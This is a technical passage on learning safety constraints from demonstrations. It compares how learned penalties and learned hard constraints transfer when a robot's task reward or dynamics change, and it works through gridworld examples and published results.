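A new task can widen the gap in reward between the forbidden route and the longer one. Liu and colleagues leave the forbidden route at 10 points and make the longer route worth less. If the learned penalty is 1.5, the longer route is worth 8 under their formula. The forbidden route is worth $10 - 1.5 = 8.5$ after the penalty, so the robot takes it. Yue and colleagues use a similar pair of routes, but they lower the safe route's reward and also raise the forbidden route's.

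Let $g$ be the reward gap in the source, $g'$ the gap in the target and $p$ the penalty for a single violation. The demonstrations guarantee only that $p > g$. An agent that maximises reward minus penalty breaks the rule in the target whenever $g' > p$, or equivalently whenever

$$g' - g > p - g.$$

The left side is how much the gap has grown, and the right side is the margin by which the penalty exceeded the old gap. In both papers' examples, the gap grows by exactly twice the margin, so the penalty fails. If the gap had grown by less than the margin, the penalty would still have worked. The examples prove that no finite margin is safe against every possible new reward, but they don't show how often the gap grows by more than the margin in realistic tasks.

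Rescaling the reward is enough to make a learned penalty fail. If a designer doubles every reward, the permitted routes keep their order and most people would call it the same task, but the extra reward for taking a forbidden route doubles while the learned penalty stays the same. The reward changes in the grid experiments by Yue and colleagues are also rescalings, because reaching the goal is the only thing rewarded. A designer who knows the scaling factor can scale the penalty to match, but most new tasks are not rescaled copies of old ones.

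A hard constraint has no margin to use up. With a limit of zero, the agent picks the policy with the highest task reward from the set

$$\{\pi : J(\pi, c) = 0\},$$

and the reward does not appear in the definition of that set. If only the reward changes, the set is the same in source and target, and a forbidden route stays unavailable however much it earns. This step is close to being true by definition. Any doubt about it concerns whether the learned cost function is right, and whether the training algorithm really finds a policy in the set.

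The conclusion that the constraint transfers better also depends on the rule being absolute. Liu and colleagues say that constraints and penalties have different inductive biases, meaning that they generalize differently from the same data. If the demonstrator in their example would enter the forbidden state for two extra points, the robot with the penalty of 1.5 has learned correctly and the robot with the constraint is too strict. The demonstrations fit both possibilities, so the designer has to know from another source that the rule is absolute.

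### A penalty of 3 on a small grid

Yue and colleagues also give an example that is small enough to check by hand. The agent starts at the bottom left of a grid with two columns and five rows, and has to reach the top left:

$$\begin{array}{|c|c|} \hline \text{goal} & \text{R5} \\ \hline \text{L4} & \text{R4} \\ \hline \text{forbidden} & \text{R3} \\ \hline \text{junction} & \text{R2} \\ \hline \text{start} & \text{R1} \\ \hline \end{array}$$

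Entering the goal earns 10 points and nothing else earns anything. The discount factor is 0.7, and in the source environment every move succeeds.

The choice that matters is at the junction. Going straight up reaches the goal in three moves, so two discounts apply and the route is worth $0.7^2 \times 10 = 4.9$. The detour through the right-hand column takes five moves and is worth $0.7^4 \times 10 = 2.401$. The demonstrator takes the detour. Yue and colleagues explain this with a penalty of 3 for entering the forbidden cell, which gives

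$$\text{up: } -3 + 4.9 = 1.9, \qquad \text{right: } 2.401.$$

The agent with the penalty correctly goes right. The two moves are equally good when the penalty is 4.9 − 2.401, or about 2.5, so a penalty of 3 leaves a margin of about half a point.

In the target environment the goal earns 20 points. The agent also slips with probability 0.3 in four cells: the junction, R2, R4 and R5. Since R2 and R4 are on the detour, the slips make it less valuable. Yue and colleagues calculate

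$$\text{up: } -3 + 9.8 = 6.8, \qquad \text{right: } 4.046.$$

The agent now goes up into the forbidden cell. To prevent this, the penalty would have to exceed $9.8 - 4.046$, or about 5.75.

Since the target changes both the reward and the dynamics, the example does not directly show which change is to blame. Making one change at a time separates them, if a slip is a uniformly random move:

| Environment | Up, before the penalty | Right | Break-even penalty | Choice with a penalty of 3 |
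|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: goal worth 10, no slips | 4.9 | 2.401 | 2.5 | Right |
| Goal worth 20, no slips | 9.8 | 4.802 | 5.0 | Up |
| Goal worth 10, with slips | 4.9 | about 2.0 | about 2.9 | Right, narrowly |
| Target: goal worth 20, with slips | 9.8 | 4.046 | 5.75 | Up |

The higher reward is enough to make the penalty fail, but the slips alone are not. The reward doesn't need to double. Without slips, the break-even penalty is always about a quarter of the goal's reward, so a penalty of 3 fails once the goal is worth slightly more than 12.

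The published figures for the target are calculated as if the move out of the junction always succeeds, even though the junction is one of the slippery cells. Including the chance of slipping there would reduce the difference between the two moves by three tenths without changing which is better. A slip would also sometimes push an agent that follows the prohibition into the forbidden cell, which is a problem for any strict prohibition.

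Now suppose the robot carries over a constraint that gives the forbidden cell a cost of 1 and sets the limit at zero. The multiplier that enforces this constraint has to exceed 2.5 in the source task and 5.75 in the target task. The cost and the limit stay the same, and the training algorithm finds the new multiplier.

### The general condition for failure

Theorem 5.3 of Yue and colleagues generalises the example. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of task reward and learned correction in the source if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the demonstrator's policy. Let $Q'(s,a)$ be the same sum in the target, using the policy a demonstrator would follow there, and let $D(s,a) = Q'(s,a) - Q(s,a)$ be the shift. In a given state, $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, $a_C$ is a forbidden action that would earn more task reward in both environments, and $a_O$ is any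 other action.

For a hard rule, the learned correction leads to unsafe behaviour in the target if some state meets these conditions:

$$Q(s,a_E) \ge Q(s,a_C), \qquad Q(s,a_E) \ge Q(s,a_O),$$

$$Q(s,a_E) - Q(s,a_C) < D(s,a_C) - D(s,a_E),$$

$$Q(s,a_O) - Q(s,a_C) < D(s,a_C) - D(s,a_O).$$

The top line means that the correction explains the demonstrations, since the demonstrator's action comes out best in the source. The other two lines mean that the move to the target favours the forbidden action over each alternative by more than that alternative's lead in the source. At the junction, going right leads by $2.401 - 1.9 = 0.501$ in the source, and going up leads by $6.8 - 4.046 = 2.754$ in the target. The shift in favour of going up is therefore 3.255, far more than the 0.501 it had to overcome. (Yue and colleagues report 3.701 for this shift, which does not match the four values they list,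 but the conclusion is the same with either number.)

The theorem establishes less than its length suggests, because its last two conditions rearrange to $Q'(s,a_C) > Q'(s,a_E)$ and $Q'(s,a_C) > Q'(s,a_O)$, which is the definition of the forbidden action looking best in the target. The theorem doesn't show how likely this is, and it is compatible with penalties that transfer safely to every task a designer cares about.

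The proof contains something more useful, a formula for where the shift comes from. Write $P$ and $P'$ for the dynamics in the source and target, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for the demonstrator's policies there. Then

$$D = M\Big[\underbrace{(r' - r)}_{\text{reward}} + \underbrace{\gamma (P' - P)\,\pi' Q}_{\text{dynamics}} + \underbrace{\gamma P\,(\pi' - \pi)\, Q}_{\text{policy}}\Big], \qquad M = (I - \gamma P' \pi')^{-1}.$$

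Multiplying by $M$ adds up each effect over the rest of a run in the target, discounting later effects. The reward term is there because the penalty only has an effect when added to the task reward, and the task reward has changed.

Yue and colleagues do the same for the expected cost $Q_c$ of a learned cost function:

$$D_c = M\Big[\gamma (P' - P)\,\pi' Q_c + \gamma P\,(\pi' - \pi)\, Q_c\Big].$$

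The robot uses the same cost function in both environments, so this formula has no reward term. According to the paper, changing the reward affects penalties but not costs.

A new reward can still affect costs indirectly, through the policy term. A demonstrator with a new task usually behaves differently, so $\pi'$ differs from $\pi$ even when the dynamics are unchanged. For a hard rule with unchanged dynamics, the policy term is zero wherever compliance is possible, because every compliant policy has an expected cost of zero and the two policies therefore give the same $Q_c$.

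For a soft constraint, the term can matter because two policies may use up the permitted cost in different places. Yue and colleagues' safety guarantee for soft constraints therefore requires that the dynamics stay the same and that every policy that was optimal in the source remain optimal in the target. Few new tasks would meet the second condition, since a new task is usually meant to make the robot do something else. The claim that constraints are unaffected by reward changes is therefore secure only for hard constraints.

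### What the guarantee for constraints covers

The positive result for constraints is Lemma 5.2 in the same paper. It uses the advantage $A(s,a)$ of an action over the demonstrator's policy, measured in task reward. An action with a positive advantage is tempting. Since the demonstrator has the best policy that obeys the rule, a tempting action must break the rule or lead to breaking it. With $A'$ for the advantage in the target, define

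$$G = \{(s,a) : A(s,a) > 0\} \,\cap\, \{(s,a) : A'(s,a) > 0\}.$$

Yue and colleagues assume that at least one state-action pair is forbidden and tempting in both environments. According to the lemma, for a hard rule, any cost function $\hat c$ that the constraint learner infers will keep the agent from taking any such action in the target environment.

The proof has two steps. First, if $(s,a)$ is in $G$ and the estimation error is small enough, then $\hat c(s,a) > 0$. Second, if $\hat c(s,a) > 0$, any policy that sometimes takes $a$ in $s$ has a positive expected cost, which exceeds the limit of zero. The second step is sound as long as the agent can reach $s$.

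The claim that the immediate cost is positive needs more care, because the conditions for a feasible cost function concern its total over the rest of the run. They require a tempting action to have a higher expected cost than the demonstrator's policy, whose own expected cost is zero under a hard rule. Written out, the requirement is

$$c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_c(s') > 0,$$

where $V_c(s')$ is the expected cost from the next state onwards. This sum can be positive even if $c(s,a)$ is zero.

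Suppose a robot can take a shortcut along a crumbling ledge, and once on the ledge it will fall whatever it does. If the cost function assigns a cost only to the fall, stepping onto the ledge has an immediate cost of zero but a positive expected cost. The lemma's proof does not cover this cost function.

The conditions come from *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by Yue, Li and Liu (2024), who avoid the problem by assuming that the model contains no states where every action breaks the rule. They note that the demonstrator has no policy in such states. In every remaining state $V_c$ is zero, so the sum reduces to $c(s,a)$ and the step holds. The ledge is then outside the model, and the cost has to fall on the action that leads to it. The lemma can be used only if the rule is represented this way, with the cost on the last action that the robot could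 still have avoided.

Even with the ledge included, the lemma's conclusion holds when the reward changes. The dynamics are the same, so the robot still falls whatever it does on the ledge, and an agent with a limit of zero still avoids stepping onto it. The conclusion is in doubt only if the dynamics also change, for instance if someone adds a way off the ledge.

For the states that remain, the 2024 paper by Yue and colleagues gives an explicit formula. Under a hard rule the cost of a tempting action is

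$$c(s,a) = \zeta(s,a)\, A(s,a),$$

where $\zeta(s,a)$ can be any positive number. The size of the cost is thus arbitrary, and the learner only has to get the sign of the advantage right. A penalty learner has to get a size right, and for transfer it has to be the right size for a reward it has not yet seen. This also explains the lemma's condition that the estimation error be small. If an action is only slightly tempting, a noisy estimate can give its advantage the wrong sign, and the learned constraint then permits it.

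The lemma's main limitation is that it covers only the set $G$. An action may be forbidden in both environments but tempting only in the target. The demonstrator had no reason to take it in the source even if it were allowed, so the feasible cost functions, which include only the costs needed to explain the demonstrations, assign it a cost of zero.

In the grid above, stepping left from R3 into the forbidden cell is such an action. This route reaches the goal in three moves, the same as going up through R4. In the source, both are worth 4.9, so stepping left has an advantage of exactly zero and no cost is needed to explain why the demonstrator avoided it. In the target, the agent may slip at R4, so going up is worth less than 9.8, while stepping left is worth 9.8. An agent whose constraint banned only the move up from the junction would take the detour as far as R3 and then enter the forbidden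 cell from the side.

A constraint on the cell itself would block both entrances, and Yue and colleagues describe the constraint this way when they introduce their example. But the lemma does not establish that a learner will generalise from the one tempting move to the cell behind it. A penalty on the cell would also have prevented the side entrance here, because with the deduction of 3, stepping left is worth 6.8, compared with about 9.1 for going up. So at R3 a penalty on the cell is safe, but a constraint on a single move is not. Whether the learner attaches the rule to a cell or to a move can therefore matter as much as whether it stores a constraint or a penalty.

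### Making the penalty larger

One objection is that the penalty of 3 was too small. A penalty of 6 would have explained the demonstrations equally well and kept the agent out of the forbidden cell in the target task. Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough finite penalty makes the optimal behaviour safe, which supports the objection. Theorem 5.3 does not contradict their result, because it only concerns penalties whose margin is too small for the change in task reward.

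But Massiani and colleagues' threshold depends on the task reward, so a penalty that was above the old threshold may be below the new one. They also note that the threshold is higher if the agent can leave the failure set. The agent can do this on the grid, where it crosses the forbidden cell and goes on to collect the full reward at the goal.

Could the demonstrations at least provide a generous estimate? If the demonstrator always chooses the best option, they reveal only that the margin is positive. A noisy demonstrator reveals a little more. Take Scobee and Sastry's model of a noisy demonstrator, with one forbidden route, one permitted route and a penalty that exceeds the gap by a margin $m$. The probability that all of $n$ demonstrations comply is

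$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}\right)^{n}.$$

The probability that all 100 demonstrations comply is less than 0.01 if the margin is 3 points, about 0.51 if it is 5 and about 0.91 if it is 7. A hundred compliant demonstrations are therefore good evidence against a margin of 3, but little evidence about whether the margin is 7 or 70. Increasing the number of demonstrations to 10,000 raises the margins that give these probabilities by only 4.6 points.

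The probability also keeps rising with the margin, so a learner that maximises likelihood would increase the penalty forever. In practice, the penalty stops growing because the output is capped, a term discourages large costs, or training ends. With other objectives, it stops sooner. The objective that Hugessen and colleagues use reaches its best value as soon as the penalty is large enough to make the demonstrator's policy optimal. In either case, the amount by which the penalty exceeds this minimum reflects the algorithm's settings and is hardly evidence about the rule.

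A designer can still choose the size of the penalty. On the grid, going up from the junction is never worth more than $0.7^2$ times the goal's reward, and every permitted route is worth at least zero, so a penalty of half the goal's reward is enough whatever the goal is worth. In general, someone who knows an upper bound on the rewards of all future tasks can multiply the learned penalty by a large factor and get what is in effect a hard constraint. This is reasonable if the bound is reliable and the learned penalty is zero on everything the rule permits. If the learner has also put small penalties on permitted acts, the large factor turns them into prohibitions. A hard constraint would have the same problem, because with a limit of zero any positive cost rules an act out.

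The objection therefore refutes the claim that penalties cannot transfer, but it doesn't apply to a penalty whose size comes from the demonstrations alone, the case Yue and colleagues analyse. A designer who stores a constraint can wait until the new reward is available to choose the penalty's size.

### Refitting the multiplier

One could object that the comparison is unfair because the robot with the constraint adjusts its multiplier in the target environment, while the robot with the penalty keeps the number it learned in the source. Hugessen and colleagues point out that a constrained problem differs from an unconstrained one with a weighted cost only because an algorithm adjusts the weight until the policy complies. On this view, the constraint's advantage after transfer comes from refitting the weight.

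To benefit from a learned constraint, the robot has to go through constrained training in the target task, and the usual method raises the multiplier only in response to violations. On the grid, where the forbidden cell has a cost of 1, the procedure that Kim and colleagues use would start with a multiplier of zero, and the agent would go through the forbidden cell in round after round until the multiplier passed 5.75. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot would break real plates. Lemma 5.2 doesn't rule them out, because it concerns only the policy at the end of successful training. If the designer can list the forbidden moves, as on a grid, it is simpler to remove them from the agent's options than to use a multiplier, but a neural network that assigns costs to continuous states doesn't provide such a list.

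A fairer comparison would let the designer increase the penalty in the target task too, multiplying the learned penalty by a factor $k$ and raising $k$ until the agent obeys the rule. The designer would need a way to tell whether the agent is obeying. The natural test is whether the agent still incurs any of the learned penalty, but using that test turns the penalty into a constraint, because it treats the penalty as a cost function with a limit of zero.

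Liu and colleagues consider this conversion and doubt that it saves any work. Recovering the cost $c$ from the learned product $\lambda^* c$ requires the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. Finding $\lambda^*$ means solving the original constrained problem, which learning a penalty was supposed to avoid. They leave the question for future research.

The obstacle is smaller for a hard rule, because the designer only has to know where the penalty is zero. But a penalty can explain the demonstrations perfectly without being zero on permitted acts. Yue and colleagues' general formula for feasible corrections contains an arbitrary function of the state, which can add bonuses and deductions that cancel out. On the grid, for example, a correction could give the agent 0.7 points for entering R3 and take away one point when it leaves on the next move. Discounting reduces the deduction to exactly 0.7,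 so adding both to the penalty of 3 changes none of the agent's choices. A designer who took every deduction as a sign of a violation would conclude that leaving R3 is forbidden, although the demonstrator leaves it on every run.

The methods of Hugessen and colleagues would discourage this correction, since they are meant to keep costs positive and the fuller version discourages costs on the demonstrator's own behaviour. They could still return a small deduction for a permitted act that the demonstrator had no reason to perform, such as entering R5. As part of a penalty, a deduction of 0.1 for entering R5 does little harm, because a new task that offers a point for going there outweighs it. If the deduction is converted into a hard constraint, R5 stays forbidden however large the new reward is.

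## Forbidden states that the demonstrations never reveal

Someone making sandwiches doesn't put a fork in the microwave, but they have no reason to use the microwave at all. Even if a robot watching them knows the exact reward for making sandwiches, it may be unable to tell whether putting a fork in the microwave is forbidden or just pointless. The difference matters when the robot's next task is to reheat a bowl of soup with a fork still in it.

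### What a known reward leaves open

For a hard constraint, Yue and colleagues require a feasible cost function to assign zero expected cost to everything the demonstrator does and a positive cost to every avoided action that would have earned more reward. It must assign zero cost to any avoided action that would not have earned more, such as putting a fork in the microwave while making sandwiches.

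The demonstrations don't justify that last requirement. Yue and colleagues define a cost function as feasible if the demonstrator's policy is optimal under it. That policy stays optimal if a cost is added to a low-reward act it already avoids. For example, the demonstrator leaves the fork out of the microwave whether or not a rule forbids putting it there. The requirement is best understood as a default assumption that an act is allowed unless there is evidence that it is prohibited.

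If a path would have earned more reward than the demonstrated one, we can infer that it breaks a constraint, but not where. For example, if the demonstrator walks around a five-cell corridor that would have been a shortcut, any one of the cells or any combination of them could be forbidden, which makes 31 possible explanations.

Recorded demonstrations leave the constraint even less certain, because they cover only the states the demonstrator visited. Kim and colleagues point out that if two constraints differ only in states the demonstrator never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. They think exact recovery of the true constraint is the wrong goal for realistic problems.

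### Two forbidden cells

The three-by-three grid is large enough to show what goes wrong. Each move costs one point as before, but the rule now forbids two cells, the centre and bottom middle:

$$\begin{array}{|c|c|c|} \hline \text{top left} & \text{top middle} & \text{top right} \\ \hline \text{start} & \textbf{centre} & \text{goal} \\ \hline \text{bottom left} & \textbf{bottom middle} & \text{bottom right} \\ \hline \end{array}$$

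The direct route crosses the centre and takes two moves. The demonstrator, who always takes a best permitted route, instead takes the four-move route along the top row. The centre must therefore be forbidden, since it is the only cell between start and goal on the direct route. The demonstration does not show whether any of the three bottom cells is forbidden. A route through them also takes four moves, so the demonstrator had no reason to prefer it even if it was permitted. All eight combinations of forbidden and permitted bottom cells explain the demonstration equally well.

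Now the goal moves to bottom right. The best permitted route goes over the top and down the right-hand side in five moves. What the robot does depends on which of the eight sets it has learned:

| Cells the learner forbids | Number of sets | Best route to the new goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre only | 1 | Three moves, through bottom left and bottom middle | Breaks the rule |
| Centre, plus bottom left, bottom middle or both | 3 | Five moves, over the top | Safe and as short as the rule allows |
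| Any set that includes bottom right | 4 | None | Task impossible |

A learner that picks the smallest constraint forbids only the centre cell and walks through the bottom middle one, while a learner that forbids every unvisited cell can't enter the new goal. Two of the three sets of forbidden cells that work wrongly include the bottom left cell, but forbidding it happens to block the same route. So a robot can be safe on a particular new task without learning the true rule.

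A learned penalty misses bottom middle in the same way. A penalty of 3 on the centre and nothing elsewhere explains the demonstration, but the agent still walks through bottom middle when the goal moves. Raising the centre's penalty to a million doesn't change the new route, which already avoids the centre. The learner needs no penalty to explain why the demonstrator avoided an act that would never have increased its reward. Storing the rule as a constraint instead doesn't stop the agent from breaking a prohibition that the learner never noticed.

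The two encodings do differ when the learner forbids too much. Suppose the new goal is worth 10 points and the learner has put a penalty of 3 on each of the four unvisited cells. The top route enters only one of them, the goal, and is worth $10 - 5 - 3 = 2$. The bottom route enters three and is worth $10 - 3 - 9 = -2$, and the best central route is worth 1. The agent takes the top route, reaches the goal and obeys the rule. With a hard constraint on the same four cells, it could not do the task, because the goal is one of them.

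### Small constraints and simple ones

Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold and Anwar and colleagues' sparsity term both favour constraints that forbid little. On the grid, this avoids needlessly forbidding the new goal, but it also leaves open the route through the bottom middle. The smallest constraint is safe to reuse only if later tasks give the agent no reason to take forbidden actions that it had no reason to take in the demonstrated task.

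A designer who knows something about the rule can fix its form in advance. Kim and colleagues gave a simulated ant robot a speed limit of 0.75 in one experiment and a straight line that it must not cross in another. They allowed only constraints linear in the ant's velocity or position. From 20 demonstrations of a single task, the learned speed limit came within 0.006 of the true one, and the slope of the learned line was correct to three decimal places. A rule of this form has only one unknown number, so it can be learned from a task where breaking it in just one direction would earn more reward. The learned rule then also applies to places the ant never approached.

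Kim and colleagues also adapted the earlier method of Chou, Berenson and Ozay to these tasks, where its errors were 0.246 and 0.311. They had to replace its search procedure, which is impractical for runs of more than 1,000 steps, so they tested a modified version of the method. When they added random noise to the demonstrator's actions, their own method no longer recovered the exact rule, but the resulting policy was still as safe as the demonstrator and earned more reward.

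Knowing a constraint's form can also make up for having very little data. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) used one demonstration for each of four simulated robots, without assuming known dynamics. They fitted a model of the dynamics to the demonstration, then searched for the constraint parameter that made the demonstrated path as close to locally optimal as possible. For a cheetah that must not go further back than −3, the search returned −2.98. For an ant with the same limit, it returned −2.05, which wrongly forbids almost a full unit of permitted space. For the squared radius of an obstacle near a quadcopter, it returned exactly the true value of 64. The ant's demonstration satisfied the optimality conditions less well, which Zhang and colleagues consider consistent with the larger error.

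All of this depends on the rule having the form the learner assumes in every state that later tasks reach. On the small grid, a learner that assumes exactly one cell is forbidden would identify the centre as that cell and conclude that the bottom-middle cell is safe, even if it is also forbidden.

### One constraint for several tasks

Kim and colleagues' main proposal is to learn from several tasks that share the rule and the dynamics but have different rewards. With $K$ tasks, their objective is

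$$\max_{c}\; \min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\; \max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K \ge 0}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ J(\pi_E^k,\, r^k - \lambda^k c) - J(\pi^k,\, r^k - \lambda^k c) \Big].$$

Each task has its own reward $r^k$, demonstrator $\pi_E^k$, learner $\pi^k$ and multiplier $\lambda^k$, but all tasks share the cost function $c$. Because the multipliers are separate, the same violation can be penalized more heavily in a task where it would earn more reward.

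The algorithm first discards every candidate cost function that gives any demonstrator an average total cost above zero. In each round, it trains one policy per task with a limit of zero on the current cost function. It then pools the behaviour from all tasks and looks for a cost function that maximises the learners' cost minus the demonstrators' cost, with a regularising term to keep the choice stable from round to round.

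On the small grid, a second demonstration from the start to bottom right would take the five-move route over the top. It would show that bottom right is permitted and that at least one of the other two bottom cells is not, which cuts the eight candidate sets to three. A third demonstration, a single move from the start to bottom left, would show that bottom left is also permitted, leaving only the true set.

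The rewards must therefore vary so that some tasks give the demonstrator a reason to enter forbidden states, where a detour would reveal the constraint, and others lead the demonstrator through permitted states that a cautious learner would otherwise treat as forbidden. Ten more demonstrations of the original task would do neither. A new task from the start to the top right wouldn't help either, because the shortest permitted route is also the shortest route overall and stays on cells that the learner already knows are safe.

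Kim and colleagues tested the idea with an ant in a maze. There were ten tasks, one for each cell in the rightmost column, and each could begin at the top left or the bottom left. The ant could pass through the walls, but every step inside one counted as a violation. The paper includes ten-by-ten maps of the true walls and of the learned constraints. The true map has 36 wall cells and 64 open ones, and all four learned maps include every true wall. They differ in how many open cells they wrongly mark as walls:

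| How the constraint was learned | False walls among the 64 open cells |
|---|---|
| From one task | 15 |
| From each task separately, then averaged | 16 |
| From each task separately, then combined by taking the highest cost | 33 |
| From all ten tasks together | 0 |

The false walls in the single-task map covered seven of the ten goal cells. Merging separately learned constraints after training was no better than using one of them, so the benefit came from training a single cost function on every task's demonstrations. The learned policies matched the demonstrators' reward and violations across the ten tasks within one round of the joint method.

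Kim and colleagues measured performance only on the ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations. A correct map should also work for other goals in this maze, but they did not test this.

Their theory does cover new tasks, under either of two conditions. The more demanding one identifies the cost function completely, apart from its scale. The theory represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy visits each state-action pair. A demonstrator's policy lies on the plane that separates safe policies from unsafe ones if its cost exactly equals the limit, and enough such points determine the plane. The condition requires as many demonstrators as there are state-action pairs. Each must have the best permitted policy for its own reward, and none may behave as a mixture of the others. A grid with nine cells and four moves per cell would need 36 demonstrators.

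Kim and colleagues call these assumptions quite strong. For a hard rule with non-negative costs, the assumptions can't hold. The points must lie in the interior of the set of achievable policies, where every reachable state-action pair has a positive frequency, but a demonstrator that obeys a hard rule never visits the forbidden pairs. The result therefore applies only to limits on average cost. Their theory allows negative costs, so good behaviour in one state can offset a violation in another.

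The other condition is that past and future tasks are random draws from one distribution and that the demonstrators obey the rule on average. Given enough tasks, the learned constraint is then nearly as safe as the demonstrators and gives up little reward, averaged over new tasks. The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but it quadruples when the permitted error is halved. A maze of 100 cells that may each be a wall has $2^{100}$ candidates. By an inequality in the proof, about 3,650 tasks are then needed to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the learned constraint permits the demonstrator's behaviour in at least nine out of ten new tasks. Ten tasks were enough in the experiment, so the guarantee is a poor guide to how many a designer needs in practice.

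Good average performance across tasks also gives little assurance when a rule must never be broken. If one kind of task makes up 1% of the distribution, there is about a 90% chance that ten randomly drawn tasks will include none of that kind. The learned constraint could fail on every such task and hardly change the average.

### Asking for informative demonstrations

A learner that can choose the demonstrator's start and goal needs only one demonstration on the small grid. The shortest route from bottom left to bottom right takes two moves and crosses bottom middle, and the next shortest takes four and crosses the centre. The demonstrator instead goes around the top in six moves. This route visits all seven permitted cells and proves that the other two are forbidden.

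*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents a method that makes such choices automatically for obstacles in continuous space. The method looks for points where a demonstrated path touches an unknown obstacle, using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any locally optimal path under constraints must satisfy. If a stretch of the path fails these conditions when the unknown constraint is left out, the obstacle must be touching the path there. The conditions also give the direction in which the obstacle lies.

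The method fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to these points. This gives a best guess of the obstacle's shape and a measure of uncertainty at every location. The method then draws several plausible obstacles from the distribution and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. For each of these points, it places a start and a goal so that the shortest path between them should touch the point. The demonstrator supplies the new paths, and the cycle repeats.

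Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They checked how often each learned constraint classified a location correctly as safe or unsafe. The table shows the error rates for a unicycle among three obstacles of different shapes and for a quadcopter near an hourglass-shaped one:

| Simulated system | Errors with chosen demonstrations | Errors with random ones |
|---|---|---|
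| Unicycle, obstacle 1 | 0.04% | 2.1% |
| Unicycle, obstacle 2 | 0% | 0.9% |
| Unicycle, obstacle 3 | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| Quadcopter | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The advantage was smaller for some simpler systems. For a point mass moving in a plane around a rectangular obstacle, the error rates were 2.4% and 3.1%. Most errors lay near the edges of obstacles, where an agent taking the shortest permitted path will go. Qiu and colleagues also ran the method on a physical robot arm with seven joints and found it more accurate than random choice, but they gave no error rates because sampling a seven-dimensional space is difficult.

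This approach assumes less about later tasks than the multi-task method does. It tries to map the whole boundary, so future goals don't need to resemble past ones. However, Qiu and colleagues did not test the learned constraints on new tasks. The demonstrator must also start wherever the learner chooses and respond with a locally optimal path, and the learner must know the dynamics and what the demonstrator is minimising. Some requested starts may be unsafe. In most of the experiments, the method required only a 55% estimated probability that a start or goal was safe, and for one type of start only 30%. Unsafe starts do no harm in a simulator, but a human demonstrator would have to refuse some requests.

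### Alternatives that nobody carried out

Without further demonstrations, a learner can still work out what else the demonstrator could have done. Zhang and colleagues do this with counterfactual KKT, a method for rules whose form is unknown. It takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, randomly changes the actions, and uses a learned dynamics model to predict where they would have led. It then estimates the reward for each variant, including what the robot could still collect after the 24 steps, and keeps each variant that has a higher estimated reward than the original.

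Zhang and colleagues prove that such a variant must break the rule somewhere. Otherwise, the demonstrator could have switched to it and earned more, which contradicts the assumption that the demonstrator was optimal. The proof requires a globally optimal demonstrator, an exact model of the dynamics and exact estimates of later reward. Zhang and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold in practice, so they checked the variants against the true rules of five simulated robots. Between 92% and 100% of the selected variants contained a violation.

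The proof doesn't show which step of a variant is forbidden. The method trains a neural network to assign the variant's steps a high average cost, although between 0% and 25% of the states in the selected variants were permitted. To keep the network from forbidding too much, a second part of the training objective requires the demonstrated steps to be permitted and approximately locally optimal. It also discourages a boundary far from those steps.

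Zhang and colleagues trained versions with only one part of the objective and measured how much each forbade. They applied the learned constraints to recordings of other policies, some of which broke the rule. The table gives the share of recorded steps that each constraint permitted:

| Robot and rule | Truly permitted | Demonstrated steps only | Variants only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, limit on forward speed | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
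| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
| Cheetah, limit on position | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker, limit on forward speed | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

Training on the demonstrated steps alone produced a constraint that permitted too much on four of the five robots. Training on the variants alone produced one that permitted nothing, and the cheetah and walker trained under it broke no rules because they hardly moved. Training on both came closest, on average, to the share of steps that the true rule permits, but the resulting constraint was too strict on every robot. For the hopper, it permitted only about half as many steps as the true rule.

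A similar share doesn't mean that the constraint permits the right steps. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the learned cost ranked forbidden steps above permitted ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The full method scored 0.99 for the cheetah but only about 0.6 for the hopper and for the ant with limited joint speeds.

Robots trained with counterfactual KKT still spent between 35% and 97% fewer steps in violation than those trained with ICSDICE, though three of the five earned less reward. ICSDICE, a method by Quan, Xu and Liu (2024), learns the constraint from demonstrations and from recordings that may include violations. Counterfactual KKT learned the constraint from rule-abiding demonstrations only. Zhang and colleagues then trained the robots on the other recordings as well, after filtering out the steps that the constraint rejected, so the full procedure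 was not free of unsafe data.

In four two-dimensional mazes, the learned maps overlapped with the true forbidden regions by 71% on average, compared with 43% for ICSDICE. Overlap is the area both maps mark as forbidden, divided by the area at least one of them marks. A planner spent 4% to 9% of its steps in forbidden regions when using the new maps, and 14% to 21% when using ICSDICE's. Part of the remaining violations came from how the robot followed its planned route, since even a planner with the true map cut corners and spent up to 6% of its steps in forbidden regions.

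Zhang and colleagues did not test the constraints under a new task reward. Reusing them would assume that the new task rewards only the kinds of violation that the old task rewarded, and only near the demonstrated paths, where the learned dynamics model is reliable. On the small grid, the method would keep the direct route through the centre and discard the routes along the bottom, because those only earn as much reward as the demonstrator's route, so bottom middle would stay open. Scoring the variants by the new task's reward would not fix this. The demonstrator was not trying to earn that reward, so a variant that earns more of it may be legal.

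## When the demonstrator's goal is also unknown

Most constraint-learning methods are given the task reward. Without it, they cannot detect when the demonstrator passed up a higher-reward option, and that choice is the main evidence that a constraint exists.

### A rule or a dislike

Suppose someone delivers parcels from an entrance to an office every day. The shortest route goes through a storeroom, but this person always walks around it. The storeroom may be forbidden, or the person may simply dislike it. The numbers below fit both explanations:

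| | The storeroom is forbidden | The person dislikes the storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| Value of going through | 9 | 4 |
| Value of going around | 7 | 7 |
| Choice | Around | Around |
| Value of going through if a box there is worth 6 | 15 | 10 |
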